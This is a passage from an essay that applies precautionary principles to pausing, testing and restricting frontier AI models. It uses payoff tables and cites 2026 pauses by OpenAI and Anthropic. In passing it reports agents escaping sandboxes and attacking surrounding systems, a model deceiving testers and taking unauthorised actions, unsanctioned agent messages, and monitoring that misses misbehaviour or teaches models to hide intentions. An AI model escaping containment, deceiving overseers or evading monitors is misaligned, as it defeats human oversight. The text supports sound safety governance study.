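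The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is well below Hartzell-Nichols's definition of a catastrophe, in which millions could suffer severely. The biology rating still fits a narrowed principle, since a pandemic could kill millions, but the cyber rating fits less well because people can repair most of the damage from most cyberattacks.

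### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent.

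OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company had enough evidence by 1 September to designate Astra as Critical. In expert-led tests, the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI had started its precautions 25 days before it confirmed the danger.

Confirmation did not lead to a longer halt, because OpenAI judged that its safeguards were now sufficient. It prepared to release the model, initially limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Its decision depended on the safeguards as well as the strength of the evidence. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers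 and account monitoring.

| Decision | Trigger | Cost | Danger it addressed | Closest principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 | Need not ruled out | Some extra computing; some harmless requests affected | Weapons misuse and theft of weights | Margin of safety |
| ChatGPT agent rated High | Ability not ruled out | Extra filters and refusals | Biological misuse | Catastrophic-harm principle |
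| GPT-5.3-Codex rated High | Ability not ruled out | Extra checks on security work | Hacking | Margin of safety |
| Astra possibly Critical | Ability not ruled out | Paused work; more monitoring | Hacking by users or the model itself | Irreversible-harm principle |
| Astra designated Critical | Ability confirmed | Delayed release; limited access | Hacking by users or the model itself | Steel's principle |

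The August decision is closest to the irreversible-harm principle because OpenAI accepted delay while it learned more. In September, OpenAI knew of a plausible mechanism for serious harm and chose a significant restriction short of a ban, as Steel's principle would recommend if the harm were catastrophic. None of these decisions followed maximin, because each company released its model despite some remaining chance of disaster.

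The restrictions on Astra also have side effects. OpenAI warns that extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If the checks prevent a defender from finding a flaw before an attacker does, they contribute to the harm they were meant to prevent. The restrictions therefore pass Steel's consistency test only if the evidence that open access would cause severe harm is stronger than the evidence that blocking defenders would. OpenAI's plan to give defenders wider access through a programme called Daybreak Blue makes the test easier to pass.

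### How large the margin is

Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far below" creates a margin of safety, because safeguards apply before a model reaches the dangerous level. The Opus 4 announcement did not quantify this margin, but the first version of the policy, in 2023, did. It aimed for tests that would give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level in effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase, so a model should not have been able to cross the whole margin between tests. But the margin measured training rather than danger, and a sixfold increase in effective compute could improve a dangerous ability a little or a lot.

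The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also requires a margin of safety. A company that signs sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but must include a margin in case the model becomes more capable after testing, the tests underestimate the model's capabilities, or the safeguards fail. The company may continue to develop, use or sell the model only if the risk is acceptable with the margin included. The margin must be appropriate, but the code gives no figure, so the company chooses the margin and must justify it to the EU's AI Office.

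Regulators in other industries often set the acceptable level of risk themselves. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that American nuclear operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per year, and that the chance of a large release of radioactivity is below one in a million. A country with 100 reactors exactly at the first limit would expect core damage about once a century. Britain relies less on numbers and requires operators to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more would be disproportionate to the benefit. In AI, by contrast, Behrens and Özcan find that thresholds are loosely defined and companies mostly govern themselves.

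Nobody could responsibly apply the nuclear limits to loss of control of AI, because there is no reliable estimate of that risk to compare with them. A regulator could still set a numerical margin for a measurable ability. In the laboratory example, suppose 12% of novices succeeded in a trial, and the rule was to multiply that result by a safety factor before comparing it with the 30% threshold. A factor of 2 gives 24%, so the model would pass, but a factor of 3 gives 36%, so it would need safeguards. A developer that could choose the factor after seeing the result could decide whether its model passed, which is a strong reason to fix the factor in advance.

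### The pauses of 2026

The largest precautions of 2026 followed incidents in which agents reached outside systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the July break-in, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. The company then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

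| Pause | What stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run restarted under new safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October | OpenAI barred internet access and abandoned one model |
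| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller research projects continued |

Anthropic said in mid-August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of OpenAI's and Anthropic's usual roles. But at the start of September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also temporarily halted some of its reinforcement learning.

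OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its most precise figure is for monitoring, which uses extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitors. If half of the company's computing were monitored, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. The monitors check a model's actions and written reasoning, and staff must pause the activity if they cannot clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company's own earlier research found that this kind of monitoring misses some misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intentions.

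Two weeks is about 4% of a year, but the model could have been delayed by less if staff did other useful work, or by more if a missed run held up later ones. OpenAI has not published enough to determine which happened.

OpenAI learned something from its pauses, so they had some option value. After the July break-in, it built a test in which models faced nearly impossible hacking tasks and could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) says the September pause covered evaluation and tool use as well as training. During that pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. According to Reuters, the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming training.

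These results are better evidence about containment than about what a more capable model would try to do. The August work was incomplete, since an agent got out in September and the later tests found more flaws. Some of the most useful information came from running models under tighter controls, so OpenAI might have learned less from a complete halt.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's November delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic chose to improve security and alignment before pretraining, and the delay did not follow an incident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Anthropic also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and Amodei said the delay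 would continue if he was not satisfied by January.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models' abilities. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer safety margin, 60 to 90 days, of every frontier developer. Two weeks would have been enough to catch the September escape, which staff stopped within hours, but perhaps not the agents' unsanctioned messages, which began in May and went largely unrecognised until July.

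Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It still argues that some delay occurred, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

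### Making a pause depend on competitors

In February 2026, before these pauses, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Management therefore chose the later delays, and could have decided otherwise without breaking the old promise.

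The change has a reasonable basis, because if one developer stops and a less careful one builds the same model a month later, the world still faces the worst case, possibly with weaker safeguards. A report described by Fudan University argues that a single laboratory that paused would fall behind without improving safety much, and that a pause should cover leading laboratories in several countries and include verification.

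But if three developers are level and each will pause only with a significant lead, none will pause, however dangerous their models are. Developers also have the most reason to cut corners when the race is close. This kind of policy restrains a developer mainly when that developer has the least to lose by pausing, so it cannot replace a rule that applies to all of them.

### The costs of delay

People who oppose slowing AI development usually argue that it would delay benefits, weaken the competitive position of the company or country that slows down, and shift the work to less careful developers. The evidence differs for each of these claims.

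Medicine is the most common example of a forgone benefit. Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he also says AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei's forecast may be right, but it is one executive's, and Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts AI's potential more than he argues for it.

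A rough calculation can show how much the case for delaying AI depends on forecasts. If AI would eventually save a million lives a year, and a six-week delay by every developer postponed this by the full six weeks, about 115,000 more people would die. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in 70,000. A five-year delay would lead to 5 million more deaths and would have to reduce the chance by more than one in 1,600. Nobody can measure reductions that small, but people who put the risk of extinction at several percent may well think a short, productive delay could achieve them.

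If only one company delays, patients lose much less, because other companies continue and may produce the same discoveries, but the company that delays may lose a great deal. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. In October, Amodei wrote that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. Both statements come from Anthropic, and neither includes a monetary estimate of the loss. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the November announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would do little financial harm.

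When one company pauses alone, society can lose much less than the company does. If customers who pay it $100 million a year move to a rival whose model is almost as useful, the company loses that revenue, but most of the money goes to the rival. Society loses only the difference in what the customers get, plus the cost of switching. If every developer pauses, no company falls behind the others, but customers and patients all wait. The unilateral pauses of 2026 are therefore poor evidence of how much society would lose from a general pause, and a company's complaint about its lost lead is not evidence that the public is worse off.

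A pause could reduce safety if AI development moved elsewhere. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees that the danger of losing to China limits what the United States can do alone. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he wants to pause AI research and development immediately and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

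This drawback grows with the length of the pause relative to the lead. A company or country several months ahead can wait six weeks and stay ahead, though with less time to deal with whatever it finds next. It would lose its lead if it waited several years. The events of 2026 therefore provide little evidence about displacement under a long pause, because OpenAI's August and September pauses lasted weeks and Anthropic's six-week delay was still under way at the start of December.

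## Whether the narrowed principles condemn frontier training or only some deployments

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 but intended to resume it. Some critics think nobody should continue the most advanced training. Others think governments should leave training alone and regulate what people do with finished models. All of them can cite uncertainty about catastrophe in their favour, so a narrowed principle is useful here only if it shows which activity to restrict.

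### Three positions on training

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would greatly outperform people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build such AI safely and control it, and strong public support for doing so. It would stop only work towards superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, has proposed a treaty that would stop frontier training now, because it would limit the computation used to train a model to less than developers use for current frontier models.

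Supporters of a prohibition argue that later controls may come too late. A model that could outwit its developer might hide its abilities during testing, or escape before the tests were finished. Nobody knows in advance which training run will produce such a model, so supporters think the last safe time to stop is before a run begins.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Howell (2024) starts from the same uncertainty and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She argues that general rules for AI models will fail to prevent harms that nobody can foresee. She prefers rules for specific uses and ways to compensate people who are harmed, such as insurance. She accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns about the technology.

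This approach suits harms that people can recover from. Insurance can compensate a patient for a faulty diagnosis, but it can't compensate anyone after human extinction, and few insurers could pay for a pandemic that killed millions. Rules about uses also don't cover harm that happens before a model has users. For example, the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was for internal research and had no customers.

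AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) explains that American companies must test a new drug in laboratories and supervised trials before they can sell it, and must watch for side effects afterwards. They may still invent dangerous compounds, because the main restriction is on sale. That works because a compound cannot get out of a laboratory by itself, but this is no longer a safe assumption about an AI agent in training.

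A third position, taken by OpenAI, is that training may continue if the developer can first justify it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

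卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review would work. After the training team writes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

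Giving each reviewer a veto is more cautious than taking a majority vote. If three reviewers each missed a fatal flaw 30% of the time and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But the reviewers would read the same documents and work for the same company, so their mistakes would probably overlap.

Applying a safety case to training also changes the safety case's usual purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic suggested in 2024 that a safety case for AI should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from both training and deploying a model. Nobody can yet calculate such a limit reliably for loss of control, so a safety case for training has to rely mostly on evidence that the model cannot escape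 and that staff would notice and stop it if it tried.

OpenAI wants governments to impose some conditions of this kind on everyone. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as the company's head of global affairs, asks for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Unlike the rules Howell prefers, these would apply to a dangerous model whatever its intended use.

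By December, OpenAI had moved somewhat closer to supporters of a prohibition. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. They argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved. The signatories of the 2025 statement would also allow development once it was safe, so the two sides mainly disagree about where to stop until then and who decides when to go further.

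### What two legal arguments for precaution ask for

Some writers apply the precautionary principle to AI without calling for an end to training. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. He argues that maximin is appropriate for AI because its future is uncertain and most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe, but he asks for regulation rather than a ban. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models. He calls the bill a small step in the right direction.

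Maximin does not support SB 1047. A developer that met every requirement might still cause a catastrophe, so the worst outcome would be the same with or without the bill. Tokson says regulation is justified if it "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk", which is a reason to make the worst outcome less likely. This is a better argument for the bill, but it is closer to Steel's principle than to maximin. Tokson also accepts that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers judged that it would prevent more benefit than harm.

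Tokson further weakens the case for maximin by arguing that people can estimate the risk of extinction. They could multiply the chances that developers build superintelligent AI, that it is misaligned, and that it then destroys humanity. For the last of these, he suggests looking at species that humans or invasive animals have driven to extinction. If these estimates were reliable, regulators would not need maximin. He thinks they are only rough, which is a reason for weighted caution, such as Farber's α-precautionary principle, rather than for considering only the worst case.

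Druzin and colleagues also ask for regulation, and they criticise existing laws for dealing only with narrower dangers such as fraud and threats to privacy. Their proposed legal duty to address the danger covers both the development and use of AI, but a state could try to fulfil it with licensing, inspections, security rules or a ban.

Some of their premises would support more than that. They distinguish the control problem, which is whether people can stop an AI system, from the alignment problem, which is whether the system behaves as people want. They think people could correct a misaligned system that they still controlled, and that an aligned system might behave well even if nobody could control it. The catastrophe comes when both control and alignment fail, and they warn that humanity may have only one chance to avoid it. Someone who believed both were likely to fail during training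 would have a reason to prohibit training.

Their legal argument is also weaker for AI than for the environment. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw "a trend" towards making it part of customary law. European Union courts have extended it to health and consumer safety. Even if precaution covers AI, its best-known wording, in the Rio Declaration, requires only that uncertainty should not delay cost-effective measures. A state could accept that wording and still deny that a halt to training is cost-effective.

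### Halting, testing or releasing

The example below, which uses invented payoffs, shows where the principles disagree. A developer can halt before training a model, train it and test it before release, or release it as soon as training ends. The model may be harmless, dangerous but containable, or dangerous and uncontainable.

| | Harmless model | Dangerous model, contained | Dangerous model, not contained |
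|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Train and test before release | 8 | −1 | −1,000 |
| Release immediately | 10 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

If the model is harmless, the developer loses 2 by testing it, because testing delays the release. If the model is dangerous and stays contained, the developer loses 1, the money spent on a model it has to scrap. Releasing any dangerous model immediately is disastrous because it ends containment.

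If the third column is realistic, maximin favours halting, because the worst outcome is 0 for halting and −1,000 for the other two options. Testing is plainly safer than immediate release, but maximin gives a developer that has ruled out halting no reason to prefer it, because both options have the same worst outcome.

If the third column is unrealistic, the worst outcome of testing improves to −1. Strict maximin still favours halting, but only by a margin of 1. Compared with testing, halting now gives up 8 if the model is harmless and saves 1 if it is dangerous, so it has the higher expected value only if the model is more than 89% likely to be dangerous. Testing has a higher expected value than immediate release if that probability is above about 0.2%. For almost anyone who is unsure about the model, a version of precaution that counts what halting gives up would favour testing.

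Gardiner's core principle leads to the same conclusion without using probabilities. People could accept a loss of 1, so the principle does not require a halt. It rules out immediate release, however, if people care little about the extra 2 they could gain by skipping the tests.

The case is harder when the third column is realistic and the gain of 8 matters. If the 8 stands for treatments that would save many lives, Gardiner's principle does not apply, and Sunstein would have to weigh those lives against the worst case. If it stands for a slightly better programming assistant, both principles favour a halt. Taleb and colleagues would halt in either case, provided that the −1,000 represents ruin and its probability is not practically zero.

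With probabilities, the answer depends on how reliable containment is. Let *d* be the probability that the model is dangerous, and *f* the probability that containment fails if it is. The expected value of testing is

8 − 9*d* − 999*df*.

If the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, testing is better than halting as long as containment would fail less than about 7% of the time. If the chance is 50%, that limit falls to about 0.7%. A model that is more likely to be dangerous therefore needs much better containment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* takes roughly this approach. It requires safeguards before deployment for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level, even if OpenAI never plans to release them.

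The third column combines two claims, that containment could fail and that the model would then cause a catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence for the first, but the evidence for the second is much weaker, since the agents that got out did limited damage. One could reasonably consider the column doubtful for current models but realistic for a model that was far better at hacking and could pursue a plan for weeks. However, a developer may not know which kind of model it has until it has trained it.

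This makes training different from logging the redwoods. The authorities could learn what the forest was worth without logging it, but a developer learns most about a model by training it. Smaller runs can help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to check how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. But OpenAI says that new complexity emerges at each level of capability, so good behaviour in a small run is limited evidence about a large one.

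### Verdicts by stage

The next table assumes that a model could realistically cause a catastrophe if it escaped or anyone could use it without restrictions. Each entry is the main precaution a principle would support at that stage.

| Stage | Catastrophic-harm principle | Irreversible-harm principle | Core principle | Steel's principle | Ruin principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Secure the weights | Secure the weights | Secure the weights | Secure the weights | Stop, unless theft and escape are practically impossible |
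| Reinforcement learning with live tools | Remove live access; perhaps halt | Wait for better containment | Remove live access; halt if the gains matter little | Remove live access | Stop |
| Internal use | Limit access and monitor | Keep the model's work traceable | Limit access | Limit access and monitor | Stop, if a hidden flaw could lead to ruin |
| Hosted release | Block dangerous uses | Release in steps | Block dangerous uses | Block dangerous uses | Stop, if misuse could lead to ruin |
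| Published weights | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

Whether the narrowed principles condemn pretraining depends on whether the developer could still stop afterwards. If the developer can secure the weights and is free to delete them, the worst result of pretraining is a wasted investment. But if competition or the money already spent made the next stage almost inevitable, the worst result of pretraining would be the same as that of the next stage, and stopping before pretraining might be the only effective precaution. Those who would prohibit training think developers are in this second position. After the September escape, OpenAI gave up a model that was already in reinforcement learning, so a developer can still stop at that stage, though stopping may be harder when the model is more valuable.

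Taleb and colleagues would demand more evidence at this stage than anyone else, because they require near-certainty from anyone who proposes an activity that risks ruin. A developer might convince Sunstein that its security is good enough for the cost, but it could hardly meet Taleb and colleagues' standard by showing that theft is practically impossible.

Reinforcement learning with live tools is the first stage at which most of the principles condemn a common way of training models. A milder alternative to stopping is to let the model use tools only in a closed environment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access. Training had continued under that rule since October, so the gain from live access seems small compared with the gain from training itself. Gardiner's condition on gains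 is therefore much easier to meet for a ban on live access than for a halt to training.

Whether the principles would condemn offline training depends on how likely the remaining barriers are to fail. OpenAI says it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training because it is less certain at that stage that a model is aligned. A gap in the isolation is therefore especially serious. The company has since built a "control room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. That would have shortened the September escape, but staff may need much longer than 35 seconds to recognise a problem before they give the order.

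The irreversible-harm principle would support waiting for better containment as long as pauses keep revealing flaws that researchers can fix, as the September pause did. A halt with no plan for learning anything would have to be justified by one of the other principles.

In internal use, a model has wider access, including to the company's code and messages, and isolation protects less. Whether the narrowed principles condemn such use depends on whether staff can find and undo what the model has done, particularly if it helped to build its successor. OpenAI's training guidelines include tamper-proof records of agents' activity, which would help investigators trace a flaw, but would not help much if the flaw was too subtle to recognise. A developer could also keep the model away from its successor's training but still use it for other work, and so lose only part of the benefit.

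A hosted release has large benefits, and the developer can withdraw it, so the core principle rarely applies to the release as a whole, though it may apply to part of the release. People would lose a great deal if a developer withdrew a widely used model, but few would lose much if the model refused to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious. The more precisely a developer can block a dangerous use, the less it has to give up, and the easier it is to meet Gardiner's condition. Precise blocking works less well for hacking, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same help.

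All five principles support withholding the weights of a model that meets the table's assumption. Publishing weights is irreversible, and the sacrifice from withholding them is usually modest because a hosted version can provide many of the same benefits. The sacrifice is larger for people who need to run a model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the break-in. The case for withholding is weaker if people can already get the model's catastrophic abilities elsewhere, because withholding it then does little to remove the worst case.

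The ruin principle covers fewer kinds of harm than the table may suggest. A chemical attack on one city would be terrible but local, so Taleb and colleagues would leave it to ordinary risk management. A cyberattack might spread worldwide without causing ruin, if people could restore the systems afterwards. The principle would apply to an engineered pandemic that could end civilisation, or to a model that nobody could stop. It condemns training such a model as well as deploying it, because even a contained model might escape.

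### One run or the whole series

These verdicts concern one model, but developers train a series of models, each usually more capable than the last. Small risks can therefore add up across the series, as in Taleb and colleagues' repetition argument.

Suppose the first run has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance doubles with each new model. The tenth run then has a chance of about 5%, and the whole series about 10%. Someone might dismiss the danger as unrealistic if they considered only the first run, but not if they considered all ten. Stopping after the eighth run would cut the total to about 2.5%, because the last two runs account for most of the risk.

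A regulator should not attribute the risk of a whole series of training runs to the first run, unless that run makes the others unavoidable. But it should consider where the series is heading. It therefore needs to judge the developer's policy, meaning the runs the developer plans and the evidence that would make it stop. A policy of training until something goes wrong is far more dangerous than one of stopping after the eighth run, even though both begin with the same eight models.

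This is the main point of disagreement between OpenAI and those who would prohibit training. OpenAI's guidelines require a new safety argument for each run, so in principle the company could stop when the argument was no longer good enough. That works only if the danger becomes visible before it becomes uncontrollable. MIRI's limit on computation would stop the series of runs at a fixed point, even if no one could recognise which run was dangerous, but it would also stop many runs that might have been harmless.

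A limit could be fixed at a higher level than MIRI's, or could rise over time, as Altman and Brockman suggest. They would base it partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At the first limit, developers would have to show they could still monitor how their models work. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more dangerous without crossing the limit, so regulators would also need to test for dangerous abilities.

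Judging runs separately also misses risks that build up across companies. If ten companies each made one run with a 1% chance of catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10%, even though each company could honestly report a risk of only 1%.

### Whether one developer's restraint removes the worst case

The payoff table gives halting a value of 0 whatever happens, which assumes that nobody else trains the same model. If a rival would train it with equally weak containment, the worst outcome of halting is also −1,000. Maximin then gives a single developer no reason to halt, though it still gives one to governments that could halt every developer, since only a general halt would guarantee the 0.

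Restraint by one developer may still make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose two companies each plan a training run with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent. If one company stops, the total chance falls from 1.99% to 1%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, stopping reduces the expected loss by 9.9, which is more than the gain of 8 the company gives up. Sunstein's expected-value grade would support stopping, and so could Steel's principle, even though the worst case remains possible.

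Stopping does not reduce the total risk, however, if the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe rises to 2% because it carries out both training runs or hurries to use its new lead. If both models would fail for the same reason, the risks are not independent, and stopping one run may help very little. A developer considering a halt therefore has to predict what its rivals will do, and it has an obvious interest in predicting that they will continue.

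A shared standard would reduce this problem. OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It argues that common rules would stop more careful companies from falling behind, but it does not say who would enforce them. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027.

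Mowshowitz also suggested a less formal arrangement. After OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of deception and unauthorised actions in tests, he proposed that Anthropic release no new model at its highest levels until the end of 2026, unless a competitor caught up or OpenAI released its next major model. Each company could see whether the other was complying, because releases are public. But the arrangement would not restrict training, which is much harder for a competitor to observe. Companies can therefore coordinate on deployment more easily than on training, even if training is more dangerous.

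### Whether a halt passes the consistency test

A pause of a few weeks passes Steel's consistency test easily, because there is a plausible way for an uncontrolled model to cause a catastrophe and no comparable evidence that so short a delay would. A long halt in one country is more doubtful, because less careful developers elsewhere could take the lead and cause the same catastrophe in the same way. The halt would fail the test if the evidence for that was as good as the evidence against training at home. An international halt with reliable verification avoids this problem, but states might go to war to enforce it, or millions of people might die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. Either would count as a catastrophe, so a halt lasting many years passes only if the evidence that training would lead to catastrophe is stronger than the evidence for either of these outcomes. Restrictions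 on live internet access or on publishing dangerous weights have much less serious side effects, so they can pass on weaker evidence than a general halt.
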